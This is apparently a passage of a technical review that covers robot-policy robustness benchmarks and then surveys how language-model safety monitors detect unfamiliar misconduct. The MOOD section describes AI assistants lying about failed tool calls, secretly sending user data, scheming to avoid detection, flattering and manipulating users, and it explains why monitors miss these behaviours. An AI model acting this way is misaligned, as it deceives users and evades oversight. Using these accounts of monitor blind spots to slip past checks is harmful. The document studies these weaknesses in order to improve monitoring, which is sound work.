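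Coding agents based on language models have a related weakness. In Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, leading models scored 75–89% when they had all the information a task required, but only 4–24% when they had to notice that something was missing or ambiguous. The difficulty comes from the instructions, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents respond to a moved goal or what their features omit. Elfeki and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can close the gap between the scores, but that would not show whether the models already had the information they needed to ask, because further training can create new features as well as teach a model to use existing ones.

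## Robot manipulation: which changes make a trained policy fail

Unlike the agent in CoinRun, a vision-language-action model (VLA) is given a description of its task. A VLA is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. In a simulator, researchers can move the camera, repaint the table or change the instruction while keeping everything else the same, then compare how much each change worsens the same policy's performance.

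Many of these comparisons start from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which leading VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny differences in where the objects start, so a policy could score well by memorizing movements.

### Seven changes to the same tasks

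*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors, one at a time, in LIBERO's 40 tasks. The researchers moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene or tilted it. They started the arm with its joints at different angles, had a language model rewrite the instruction, and changed the lighting, the textures of the room and table, and the sharpness of the image. They changed the layout by adding objects or by moving the one the robot had to handle.

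The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the ten policies tested. The first column is OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of the open-source VLA OpenVLA, which normally uses a camera on the robot's wrist and another that views the whole scene. The second is a version trained without the wrist camera. The third is π0, a VLA with a different architecture.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
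|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Blur, fog and other image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |

Averaged over all ten policies, performance fell by 62 points with a new viewpoint, 60 with a new starting pose, 40 with image noise, about 30 each with changes in layout and lighting, 25 with reworded instructions and 23 with a new background. These averages don't show which factor is inherently hardest, because camera angle and table texture have no common unit. Some of the camera positions were far from the original, although Fei and colleagues call their changes modest. They also didn't match the changes by visual distance before comparing them, as Yang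 and colleagues had done with sketches and new objects.

The wrist camera explains part of the pattern. It moves with the arm, so shifting the scene camera doesn't affect its view. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three policies that had performed well under new lighting still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both cameras blacked out, their success rates fell almost to zero.

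Changes also did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest, which matters because a robot in a new kitchen would meet several at once. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57% of the time with a moved camera and 86% with a new background. If the two effects were independent, it would have succeeded about half the time with both changes, but it succeeded only 38% of the time. Twelve of the 15 pairs of changes tested showed a statistically significant interaction.

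### What later policies still find hard

Policies have improved since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success on the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark, where OpenVLA-OFT had scored 69.6%. Its policy reached 96.2% when the starting pose changed, so that weakness was not inherent to learned policies. Viewpoint changes remained a problem. The version of ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.8% on the original tasks and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training.

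Policies in newer benchmarks are also most vulnerable to camera changes. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) keeps the tasks the same and changes only the robot's physical set-up. Nine VLAs succeeded on 93–98% of the standard tasks. Among the eight tested on every group of tasks, success fell to 77% at medium severity and 51% at the highest, and camera placement did the most damage. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of the policy GR00T-N1.7 fell from 63% to 46% to 29% across three increasing levels of camera shift, but stayed between 61% and 67% when brightness changed.

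Training on varied data helps mainly with the factors that vary in it. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on about 20,000 additional successful runs that varied the camera but not the starting pose. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera result overstates how well the policy handles new angles, because the angles in the added runs differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees.

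### Sorting the changes

Changes in lighting, background and blur affect how the scene looks but not the movement that completes the task. They are examples of covariate shift, like the fog in the bird photographs. Rewording an instruction is also covariate shift, but in the text input.

A moved camera is harder to classify. While the camera stays fixed, each point in the image corresponds to roughly the same place on the table, so a policy can learn to map image positions directly to table positions. When the camera moves, this shortcut sends the gripper to the wrong place. The table edges and the arm usually still show where the camera is, so a policy that used those cues could find the right movement. Formally this is covariate shift, but for a policy that relies on the shortcut it acts as a broken spurious correlation.

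The starting pose raises the same difficulty. A policy that tracks the gripper as it approaches the bowl can correct for an unusual start, but a memorized sequence of movements only works from the usual pose.

The layout test combines two changes with very different effects. Fei and colleagues added objects that had not appeared in the original scenes, drawn from a collection of 416, and five of the ten policies, including π0, lost little. *LIBERO-MOR* similarly found that GR00T-N1.7's success rose from 72% to 82% as the added-object test became more severe. When Fei and colleagues moved the target object instead, success dropped sharply. A detector that looks for unfamiliar objects would therefore flag many scenes that these policies can handle, and it might accept a scene in which the target, a familiar can of soup, has moved.

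The added objects aren't quite new classes, though, because the robot never has to pick them up. A closer case, discussed below, is a robot trained to grasp mugs that then has to grasp bowls. Even that comparison with image classifiers is loose, because the robot may have a movement that lifts a bowl, while a classifier with only two bird labels has no correct answer for a cat.

### When the robot performs the old task

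The remaining change is to the instruction, with the scene left as it was. Fei and colleagues replaced the object named in the instruction with another object in the scene, so that a request to put the alphabet soup in the basket became a request to put the butter there. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the runs they examined, the arm still carried out the original task and put the soup in the basket. In training, the scene alone had always been enough to determine which object to fetch, so a policy could do well without using the instruction.

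In the examples that Fei and colleagues describe, a moved camera made the policy misjudge where the object was, and a new starting pose sent the arm along a poor path. These are competence failures, unlike the soup delivery, in which the arm kept its skill but did the wrong task, much like the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. The evidence for this distinction is mostly example runs. Fei and colleagues don't give the share of failed runs in which the robot completed the old task, a figure that would separate the two kinds of failure.

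They conclude that the policies tend to ignore language completely, but Zhou and colleagues' results in *LIBERO-PRO* suggest that this is too strong. *LIBERO-PRO* tests reworded instructions separately from changed tasks, and also changes the objects' appearance, their positions and the workspace. The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 runs for OpenVLA and π0.5, a successor to π0.

| Change | OpenVLA: bowl on plate | π0.5: bowl on plate | π0.5: cream cheese in bowl |
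|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Objects' colour, texture or size | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Objects' positions | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Reworded instruction | 100 | 92 | 98 |
| Different task | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Different workspace | 100 | 4 | 94 |

These tasks come from LIBERO's Goal suite, in which all ten tasks share one scene. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA succeeded every time at putting the bowl on the plate, on the stove and on top of the cabinet. Only the instruction distinguishes these tasks, so the policy must have used it. But it never succeeded at a changed task, even though Zhou and colleagues built those tasks from actions and objects in the training data. The simplest explanation is that the policy uses the instruction to select a movement it has learned, but can't use it to put together a new one.

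The rest of Fei and colleagues' data also fits this. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99% of the time in the Object suite, where the scene shows which task to do, but only 53% in the Goal suite. Their rewordings were harder than those in *LIBERO-PRO*; one replaced "plate" with "the flat surface used for holding food". They also tried blank instructions and report a significant drop only on LIBERO's long tasks, which is puzzling because a policy with no instruction should have to guess in the Goal suite. In *LIBERO-MOR*, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 61–62% of the time at every level of paraphrasing, but the heaviest typing errors cut its success to 43%, so the text did make a difference.

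The arm that fetches the soup may not be pursuing the soup. Zhou and colleagues replaced the target object with an unrelated one, moved it, removed it or gave the policy a nonsense instruction. In the example they show, the arm took nearly the same path each time. An agent whose goal was the soup would have gone to the soup's new position. An arm that reaches for an empty spot looks more like what Langosco and colleagues call a device, a fixed rule from observations to actions, and its competence doesn't extend beyond the trained scene. The arm's behavior under a swapped instruction therefore looks like goal misgeneralization, but the policy may have memorized a movement instead of learning a wrong goal.

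After the objects were moved, π0.5 put the cream cheese in the bowl 98% of the time but never managed to put the bowl on the plate. Its reported average over the Goal suite, 38%, doesn't show how much its success varied between tasks.

### Flagging only the changes that raise the cost

Many visible changes are harmless, so a useful detector for robots should respond to the harmful ones. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) defines a new set of environments as out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. The cost is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one.

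They first train the policy in a way that gives an upper bound on its expected cost in familiar environments. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that cost is no higher than

$$\overline{C} = C_S + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}.$$

Here $C_S$ is the average cost over $m$ training environments. The method treats training as a change from one probability distribution over policies, $P_0$, to another, $P$, and then draws a single policy from $P$. $D_2$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The bound gets tighter as $m$ grows and looser as $D_2$ grows.

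The robot then tries the task in $n$ new environments and records its average cost, $C_{S'}$. A short run of bad luck could push this up, so the detector subtracts a margin before comparing it with the bound. It raises a flag if

$$C_{S'} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} > \overline{C}.$$

The probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta + \delta'$. A similar test in the other direction checks whether the new environments are no worse than the old ones. If neither test succeeds, the result is "unknown".

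For an arm trained to grasp mugs, the bound was 0.10 with $\delta = 0.01$. The team allowed 5% false alarms in total, which leaves 0.04 for $\delta'$. With ten grasps the margin is 0.40, so the detector flags the new objects if more than half of the grasps fail. With three grasps the margin is 0.73, so all three must fail. On a real arm, three bowls were enough to trigger the detector. The guarantee assumes the number of trials is fixed in advance, so checking after each grasp and stopping at the first flag could produce more than 5% false alarms.

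The advantage over ordinary novelty scores was clearest with a drone that chose manoeuvres from a depth image to avoid obstacles. One simulated test changed the number and positions of the obstacles but left the drone's expected cost almost the same. MSP flagged all the test sets as out-of-distribution and Max-Logit flagged 98.6% of them, while the task-driven detector flagged 0.1%. In a second test, with a real drone, a fan blew wind of up to about 5 metres per second across the course. Wind doesn't appear in a depth image, so it doesn't affect a score computed from the policy's output. The task-driven detector flagged the strongest wind because the drone flew closer to the obstacles.

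The guarantee makes the detector conservative. When the team narrowed the gaps between real obstacles, ten flights did not give it enough evidence to flag the change. The larger drawback is that the detector can respond only after the robot has done badly, which is acceptable when the robot is handling mugs but not when it is performing surgery. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, though the prediction would need a signal available before the failure.

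### Warnings during a single run

*SAFE* (2025) looks for such a signal in the policy's own features. When the researchers plotted the last-layer features of one VLA, failing runs of different tasks drifted into the same region. They therefore trained a small network $g$ on both successful and failed runs. At each step it turns the features $e_\tau$ into a number between 0 and 1, and the score adds these up:

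$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. A second version uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

To limit false alarms, *SAFE* uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past examples without assuming a particular distribution. It uses the scores of successful runs to set an upper limit that varies over time. A new successful run stays below this limit from start to finish with probability $1-\alpha$, where the user chooses $\alpha$. This guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble those used to set the limit. *SAFE* sets the limit on one group of tasks and tests it on others, so the guarantee may not hold there.

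The table gives AUROC in per cent for telling failed runs from successful ones, on tasks the detector had not seen. SimplerEnv is another simulator. The distance scores compare how far a run's features are from those of successful runs and from those of failed runs.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely action token | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – |
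| Mahalanobis distance | 58.9 | 83.8 | 74.3 | 52.8 |
| Nearest neighbours, by cosine | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| LogpZO | 52.9 | 83.1 | 73.2 | 74.7 |
| SAFE, simple network | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 |

The score in the first row is the closest to MSP. OpenVLA and π0-FAST output movements as tokens, each with a probability, and the score uses the least probable token. MSP was among the best ways to predict a classifier's errors, but for OpenVLA the token score was barely better than chance. This may be because an arm can often reach an object in several equally good ways, so low confidence in one movement doesn't necessarily mean the policy will fail. *SAFE* was clearly best in two columns and about level with simpler scores in the other two.

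LogpZO comes from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025). Because nobody can collect examples of every failure in advance, the paper's detectors learn only from successful runs and treat departures from them as warnings. In simulation, their best balanced accuracy averaged about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. For the comparison above, the *SAFE* team also gave LogpZO failed runs, but it still did worse on new tasks than on familiar ones.

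*SAFE*'s main results compare policies and tasks, so they don't show whether the detector works as well after a camera shift as after a change of lighting. In the LIBERO tests, the policies had already trained on the tasks that were new to the detector.

The failures that *SAFE* illustrates (missed grasps, poor insertions, slipping objects and an arm that freezes) are all losses of competence. If a robot is asked for butter but smoothly puts the soup in the basket, its features may resemble those of a successful run, and a detector trained on fumbled grasps could easily miss the mistake. The task-driven detector would catch it after a few trials, but only if its cost depends on which object ends up in the basket. If the cost depends only on whether the arm lifted something, the soup would count as a success.

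## Language-model monitors: missed misconduct and false alarms on Swahili

Developers of AI assistants often run a second model, a monitor, that reads conversations and flags harmful ones. A common type, the guard model, is a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Like a robot's failure detector, it may miss kinds of failure that are absent from its training data. A novelty detector needs no examples of misconduct, so it might catch what the guard model misses. But text can also be new in harmless ways, such as a change of subject or language.

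### Perplexity and confidence on unfamiliar text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared two scores on text. One was MSP, from a classifier they had trained on familiar texts. The other was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

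A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The team trained the language model further on the familiar texts, so unfamiliar texts should have a higher perplexity.

They divided a text's features into semantic features, which correlate with the label, and background features, which are independent of it. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. The water in Waterbirds would not count as background in this sense, because it correlates with the label. The table gives AUROC in per cent for four of their tests. SNLI, RTE, MNLI and HANS are datasets of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first.

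| Familiar texts | New texts | Perplexity | MSP | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| Film reviews | Business reviews | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 points |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 points |
| MNLI | HANS | 98.3 | 55.0 | – |

MSP did better on both tests with new classes, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 changes of background. But perplexity did not track the loss of accuracy. It flagged business reviews even more reliably than the RTE pairs, although accuracy fell by 22.6 points on the RTE pairs and was slightly higher on business reviews than on film reviews. MSP was close to chance at flagging the business reviews because the classifier was still confident and accurate on them.

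HANS tests a broken spurious correlation. Its sentence pairs share most of their words. In MNLI, that overlap usually means the second sentence follows from the first, but in these pairs it doesn't. MSP barely detected the change. Perplexity detected it almost perfectly, though probably because a program had written the pairs from templates with unusual syntax. When people made small edits to film reviews to reverse the verdict, neither score worked well (AUROC was 53.5% for perplexity and 63.7% for MSP). On a set of pairs that repeated a lot of wording, perplexity's AUROC was only 4.5%, because repetition is easy for language models to predict.

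### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines whether novelty detection helps with misconduct that a guard model has never seen. Most earlier work of this kind covered only jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Many of the earlier detectors also used only the prompt, although Tint's *PROOD* scored the prompt and the response together.

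Existing guard models have learned from so much safety data that it is hard to find misconduct that is new to them. For their benchmark, MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution"), Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations that left out several known kinds of misconduct. They took the users' prompts from an existing collection, had a language model write responses with a chosen level of harm, and used another model's harm scores to label the results safe or unsafe.

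The seven test sets contain:

- jailbreaks;
- lies about tools, in which the assistant claims that a failed tool call succeeded or pretends to have a tool that it lacks;
- hidden tool calls, such as sending a user's data to someone else without saying so;
- insecure code;
- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection;
- extreme sycophancy, or flattery at the expense of the truth;
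- controlling responses, which subtly push the user towards harmful actions.

The first four sets use unfamiliar prompts. The last three use prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and only their responses are new.

The team used a language model to check samples of the guard model's training conversations for each kind of misconduct. For most kinds, the checker flagged under 3% of conversations, and the team attributes most of these matches to the checker's mistakes. It flagged 7.8% for controlling responses, so that set may be less novel than the others.

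The monitor flags a conversation $x$ if its score $S(x)$ is above a threshold $t$, which the team set so that

$$P_{\text{familiar, safe}}\big(S(x) > t\big) = 0.01.$$

The familiar safe test set has 2,160 conversations, so about 22 of them score above the threshold. Recall is the share of a misconduct set that the monitor flags. A score unrelated to misconduct would have a recall of about 1%.

### Adding novelty to the guard model's score

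Feng and colleagues tested two main novelty scores. For perplexity, they trained a language model on the safe training conversations and averaged its per-token perplexity over each test conversation. For Mahalanobis distance, they took the guard model's last-layer activations at the final token and measured how far these were from those of safe training conversations. They then added the novelty score to the guard model's score:

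$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller. The team chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the unseen misconduct did not influence the choice. To combine all three scores, they put the two novelty scores on a common scale and averaged them.

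The monitor was meant to flag a conversation that looked either unsafe or unfamiliar, but in a weighted sum a strong safe score can cancel out a high novelty score. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5. A conversation at a distance of 90 gets 9 points for novelty, which alone is above the threshold. If the guard model scores it −6, strongly indicating that it is safe, the total is 3 and the monitor accepts it.

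The table gives recall in per cent for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lies about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
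| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

The paper's headline average rises from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unseen kinds alone, it rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, and nearly all of that increase comes from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling responses. Each of these monitors misses more than 90% of cases of lying about tools, hidden tool calls and insecure code.

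An ensemble of five guard models, using the highest of their alarm scores, averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard model. The five models' scores were highly correlated, which fits Li and colleagues' argument about ensembles.

The gain from Mahalanobis distance depends on which version is used and how many false alarms are allowed. The version in the table added 6 points, but the five others the team tried, which used an untuned model's activations or combined the activations of all tokens, added only 0.5 to 1.8. This comparison used the misconduct sets themselves, so the chosen version may look better than it would on new misconduct. Mahalanobis distance added about 12 points when the monitor could flag 2% of familiar safe conversations and about 1 point when it could flag 0.5%, according to the paper's appendix, whose figures at 1% differ slightly from those above.

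Feng and colleagues also report that novelty detection helped more than making the guard model 20 times larger, but this holds for only one of their two model families. Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 36.7% with both detectors, while the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 36.0% without them. In the Gemma family, the smallest model reached 34.8% with both detectors, compared with 40.4% for the largest model alone. Adding both detectors to that largest model raised its score by only 0.4 points, possibly because the team had not adjusted its training settings for a model of that size.

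### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure false alarms, the team machine-translated 500 harmless conversations from the familiar test data into Swahili. A good translation preserves a conversation's meaning, so the label stays "safe" and the change is a covariate shift.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
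| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili but fewer than 3% of the lies about tools. Image detectors made a similar mistake when they ranked sketches of known things as more novel than photographs of new things. The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to familiar kinds of conversation. If 2% of an assistant's harmless conversations were in Swahili, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 3%.

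Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define what the Mahalanobis detector treats as familiar reduced false alarms to 7.6%. Mahalanobis distance scales by the variance of that data, which may explain why so few examples can matter. For example, if English conversations have a variance of 1 in the direction that separates them from Swahili, and Swahili ones lie 100 units away, that direction adds 10,000 to the squared distance. Putting 20 Swahili conversations among 40,000 English ones raises the variance to about 6, which reduces the contribution to about 1,700.

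Someone still has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless. Swahili no longer looks unfamiliar after the fix, so the detector might also accept harmful Swahili conversations. MOOD can't measure this because the 44.8% recall comes from the original misconduct sets, none of which is in Swahili.

The guard model's 0% likewise doesn't show that it understands Swahili, because a model that called everything in Swahili safe would also score 0%. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested several other guard models on prompts in ten African languages, including Swahili. Nearly half of the models had an F1 score of about 53% or less at separating safe prompts from unsafe ones. The dataset has about equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing would score about 50%.

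Monitors without a novelty detector have the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) evaluated 22 language models as monitors and found that those with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms.

### Why lies about tools get through

Feng and colleagues don't divide their test sets into changed inputs, new classes and broken correlations, so this grouping is an interpretation. Jailbreaks are close to covariate shift because they are mostly familiar kinds of harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Sycophancy, scheming and controlling responses are new kinds of misconduct, but "unsafe" is still the right label for them, so they are more like the new subclasses in FD-Shifts than like a cat shown to a bird classifier. Lies about tools come closest to a broken spurious correlation.

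In the training data, tool calls always succeed and the conversations that contain them are labelled safe. A guard model can therefore learn to treat a tool call as a sign of safety. In one test conversation, a user asks for a playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. The guard could miss this false claim because the conversation still contains a tool call.

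The recall figures support this explanation. The guard model flagged 0.6% of the lies about tools, less than the 1% of ordinary safe conversations that its threshold allows. It also flagged insecure code less often than safe conversations, perhaps because most code in the training data was harmless. Feng and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, which would require changing the cue, for example by adding failed tool calls that the assistant reports honestly.

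Perplexity misses these lies for another reason. It averages over the whole conversation, so a few odd words have little effect. A conversation of 400 tokens with an average surprise ($-\log p$) of 2 per token has a perplexity of 7.4. If ten of those tokens have a surprise of 8 instead, perplexity rises only to 8.6. Flattery tends to be spread over many words, and if 100 tokens have a surprise of 4, perplexity reaches 12.2. The team's maps of individual tokens showed many surprising words in a sycophantic reply and very few in a conversation where the assistant was asked to order a pizza and called a mortgage calculator. Tool calls also follow a fixed format, which may make them easy to predict, like the repeated wording in the tests by Arora and colleagues. Adding perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%.

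Google DeepMind researchers met the same problem with long inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Probes that had learned from short prompts did not generalize well to long ones, where the harmful part may be a small fraction of the text. A simple probe averages a score over all $n$ tokens. The team's MultiMax probe takes the highest score instead,

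$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j, \qquad f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_h^{\top}y_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $y_j$ is a processed version of it, and $w$ and the $H$ vectors $v_h$ are learned weights. If one token in a thousand scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01 but the maximum is 10. MultiMax improved results on long inputs, but broad generalization also required varied training data, and the probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them. Taking a maximum is no cure in itself. When Feng and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance from the highest value of each activation across the conversation, the monitor caught none of the lies about tools.

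The ordinary Mahalanobis detector uses the final token, so averaging can't explain its misses. Feng and colleagues suggest that a guard model's activations can collapse distinctions that its training didn't require, much as the CoinRun agent may have learned little about the coin. When they plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model in two dimensions, familiar conversations lay along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses also lay near this line, so measuring distance from familiar conversations could add little. Tool conversations and insecure code lay further away and had the largest relative gains in recall.

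Those relative gains are misleading because recall started near zero. Adding Mahalanobis distance to this model raised recall from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on lies about tools, compared with a rise from 32.0% to 54.2% on jailbreaks. If insecure code lies far from the training data, collapsed features can't be the only reason the monitor misses 97% of it. The guard model's confidence that the code is safe may cancel the novelty score in the weighted sum. The team doesn't report how many of these conversations the distance alone would flag, which would help settle the question.

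### Training on more kinds of misconduct

Feng and colleagues tested whether a guard model trained on enough kinds of misconduct would recognize the next kind without a novelty detector. They added some of the misconduct sets to the training data.

Some of the sets are similar, which may be the only reason that training on hidden tool calls raised recall on lies about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. To test whether variety also helps, the team compared two arrangements for each held-out kind. In the first, they trained six guard models, each with one of the other six kinds added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the second, they trained one guard model on all six kinds together. Both arrangements benefit from similar sets, so if the single model does better, variety itself must have helped. The table gives recall in per cent for Gemma 2 9B.

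| Held-out kind | Original guard model | Any of six models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Lies about tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

Varied training data clearly helped monitors detect scheming and hidden tool calls. For scheming, the single model did better with all six base models the team tried. Elsewhere it did about as well or worse, and insecure code remained almost undetectable. The team concludes that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone.

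The comparison probably favors the six models over the single one, because each of the six may flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. Together they may flag up to 6%, while the single model flags 1%. Similar recall with fewer false alarms would already be an improvement. The model trained on all six kinds also did better than the original guard model on every held-out kind.

Developers may need only a few examples to add a new kind of misconduct to the training data. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with one to ten examples of misconduct, adding many harmless conversations generally worked better than using equal numbers of harmless and misconduct examples. This could help a developer soon after the first incident of a new kind.

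### Holding out whole datasets

Ordinary test scores can hide all of these problems. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 samples from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, requests for harmful content and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads). In standard cross-validation, each test sample comes from a dataset that also supplied training samples. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains the probe on all but one dataset and tests it on the remaining one. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

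| Model whose activations the probe reads | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 99.8 | 84.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 99.8 | 82.9 |

On the Llama model, the loss of accuracy ranged from 1.2 points on one dataset to 25.4 on another. The results also varied between models in ways that could not have been predicted from cross-validation. A probe on the Llama model detected 98.9% of one set of attacks on agents, while a probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of them.

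Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can use any feature that identifies one of these datasets as a shortcut to the label. A classifier trained to identify a sample's dataset was right up to 96.6% of the time. A probe could learn, for example, that office emails are harmless because all the emails from one company archive are. When Fomin left that archive out of training, the probe flagged 17% of the archive's emails as malicious, another case of false alarms on a new kind of harmless text. Single-label datasets don't explain all of the loss, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels.

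To find shortcuts, Fomin split the activations into more interpretable features and measured how well each feature's weight $w_j$ in the classifier survived the removal of a dataset:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j^{(-i)}$ is the weight after training without dataset $i$. If a weight of 2 falls to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, $r_j$ is 3%, and the feature's usefulness depended on that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on the Llama model, 14 had an $r_j$ below 50%. Removing those 14 hardly changed the AUROC, because other features took over, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

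Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap, including reweighting the samples and training the probe to ignore which dataset a sample came from. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. Detection improved by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that some of these directions carry information about both the dataset and the danger.

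Part of the measured gap may be an artefact of pooling. Leaving out each dataset in turn produces a different probe each time, and the AUROC is calculated from all their scores together. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC can fall even when each probe ranks its own samples well. Consistent with this, Fomin reports that the best threshold varied widely between probes. But a developer who has to fix a threshold before deployment would face the same difficulty.

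*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic data to recognize conversations that might lead to significant harm. A workshop abstract of this work reports an average AUROC above 91% on unfamiliar real-world data and describes this as robust generalization. Fomin's probe on the Llama model had almost the same AUROC, but it looks like a failure next to 99.6%. Neither figure shows how well a monitor would do at MOOD's threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations followed normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 91% would catch only about a third of the harmful ones while flagging 1% of the harmless ones.
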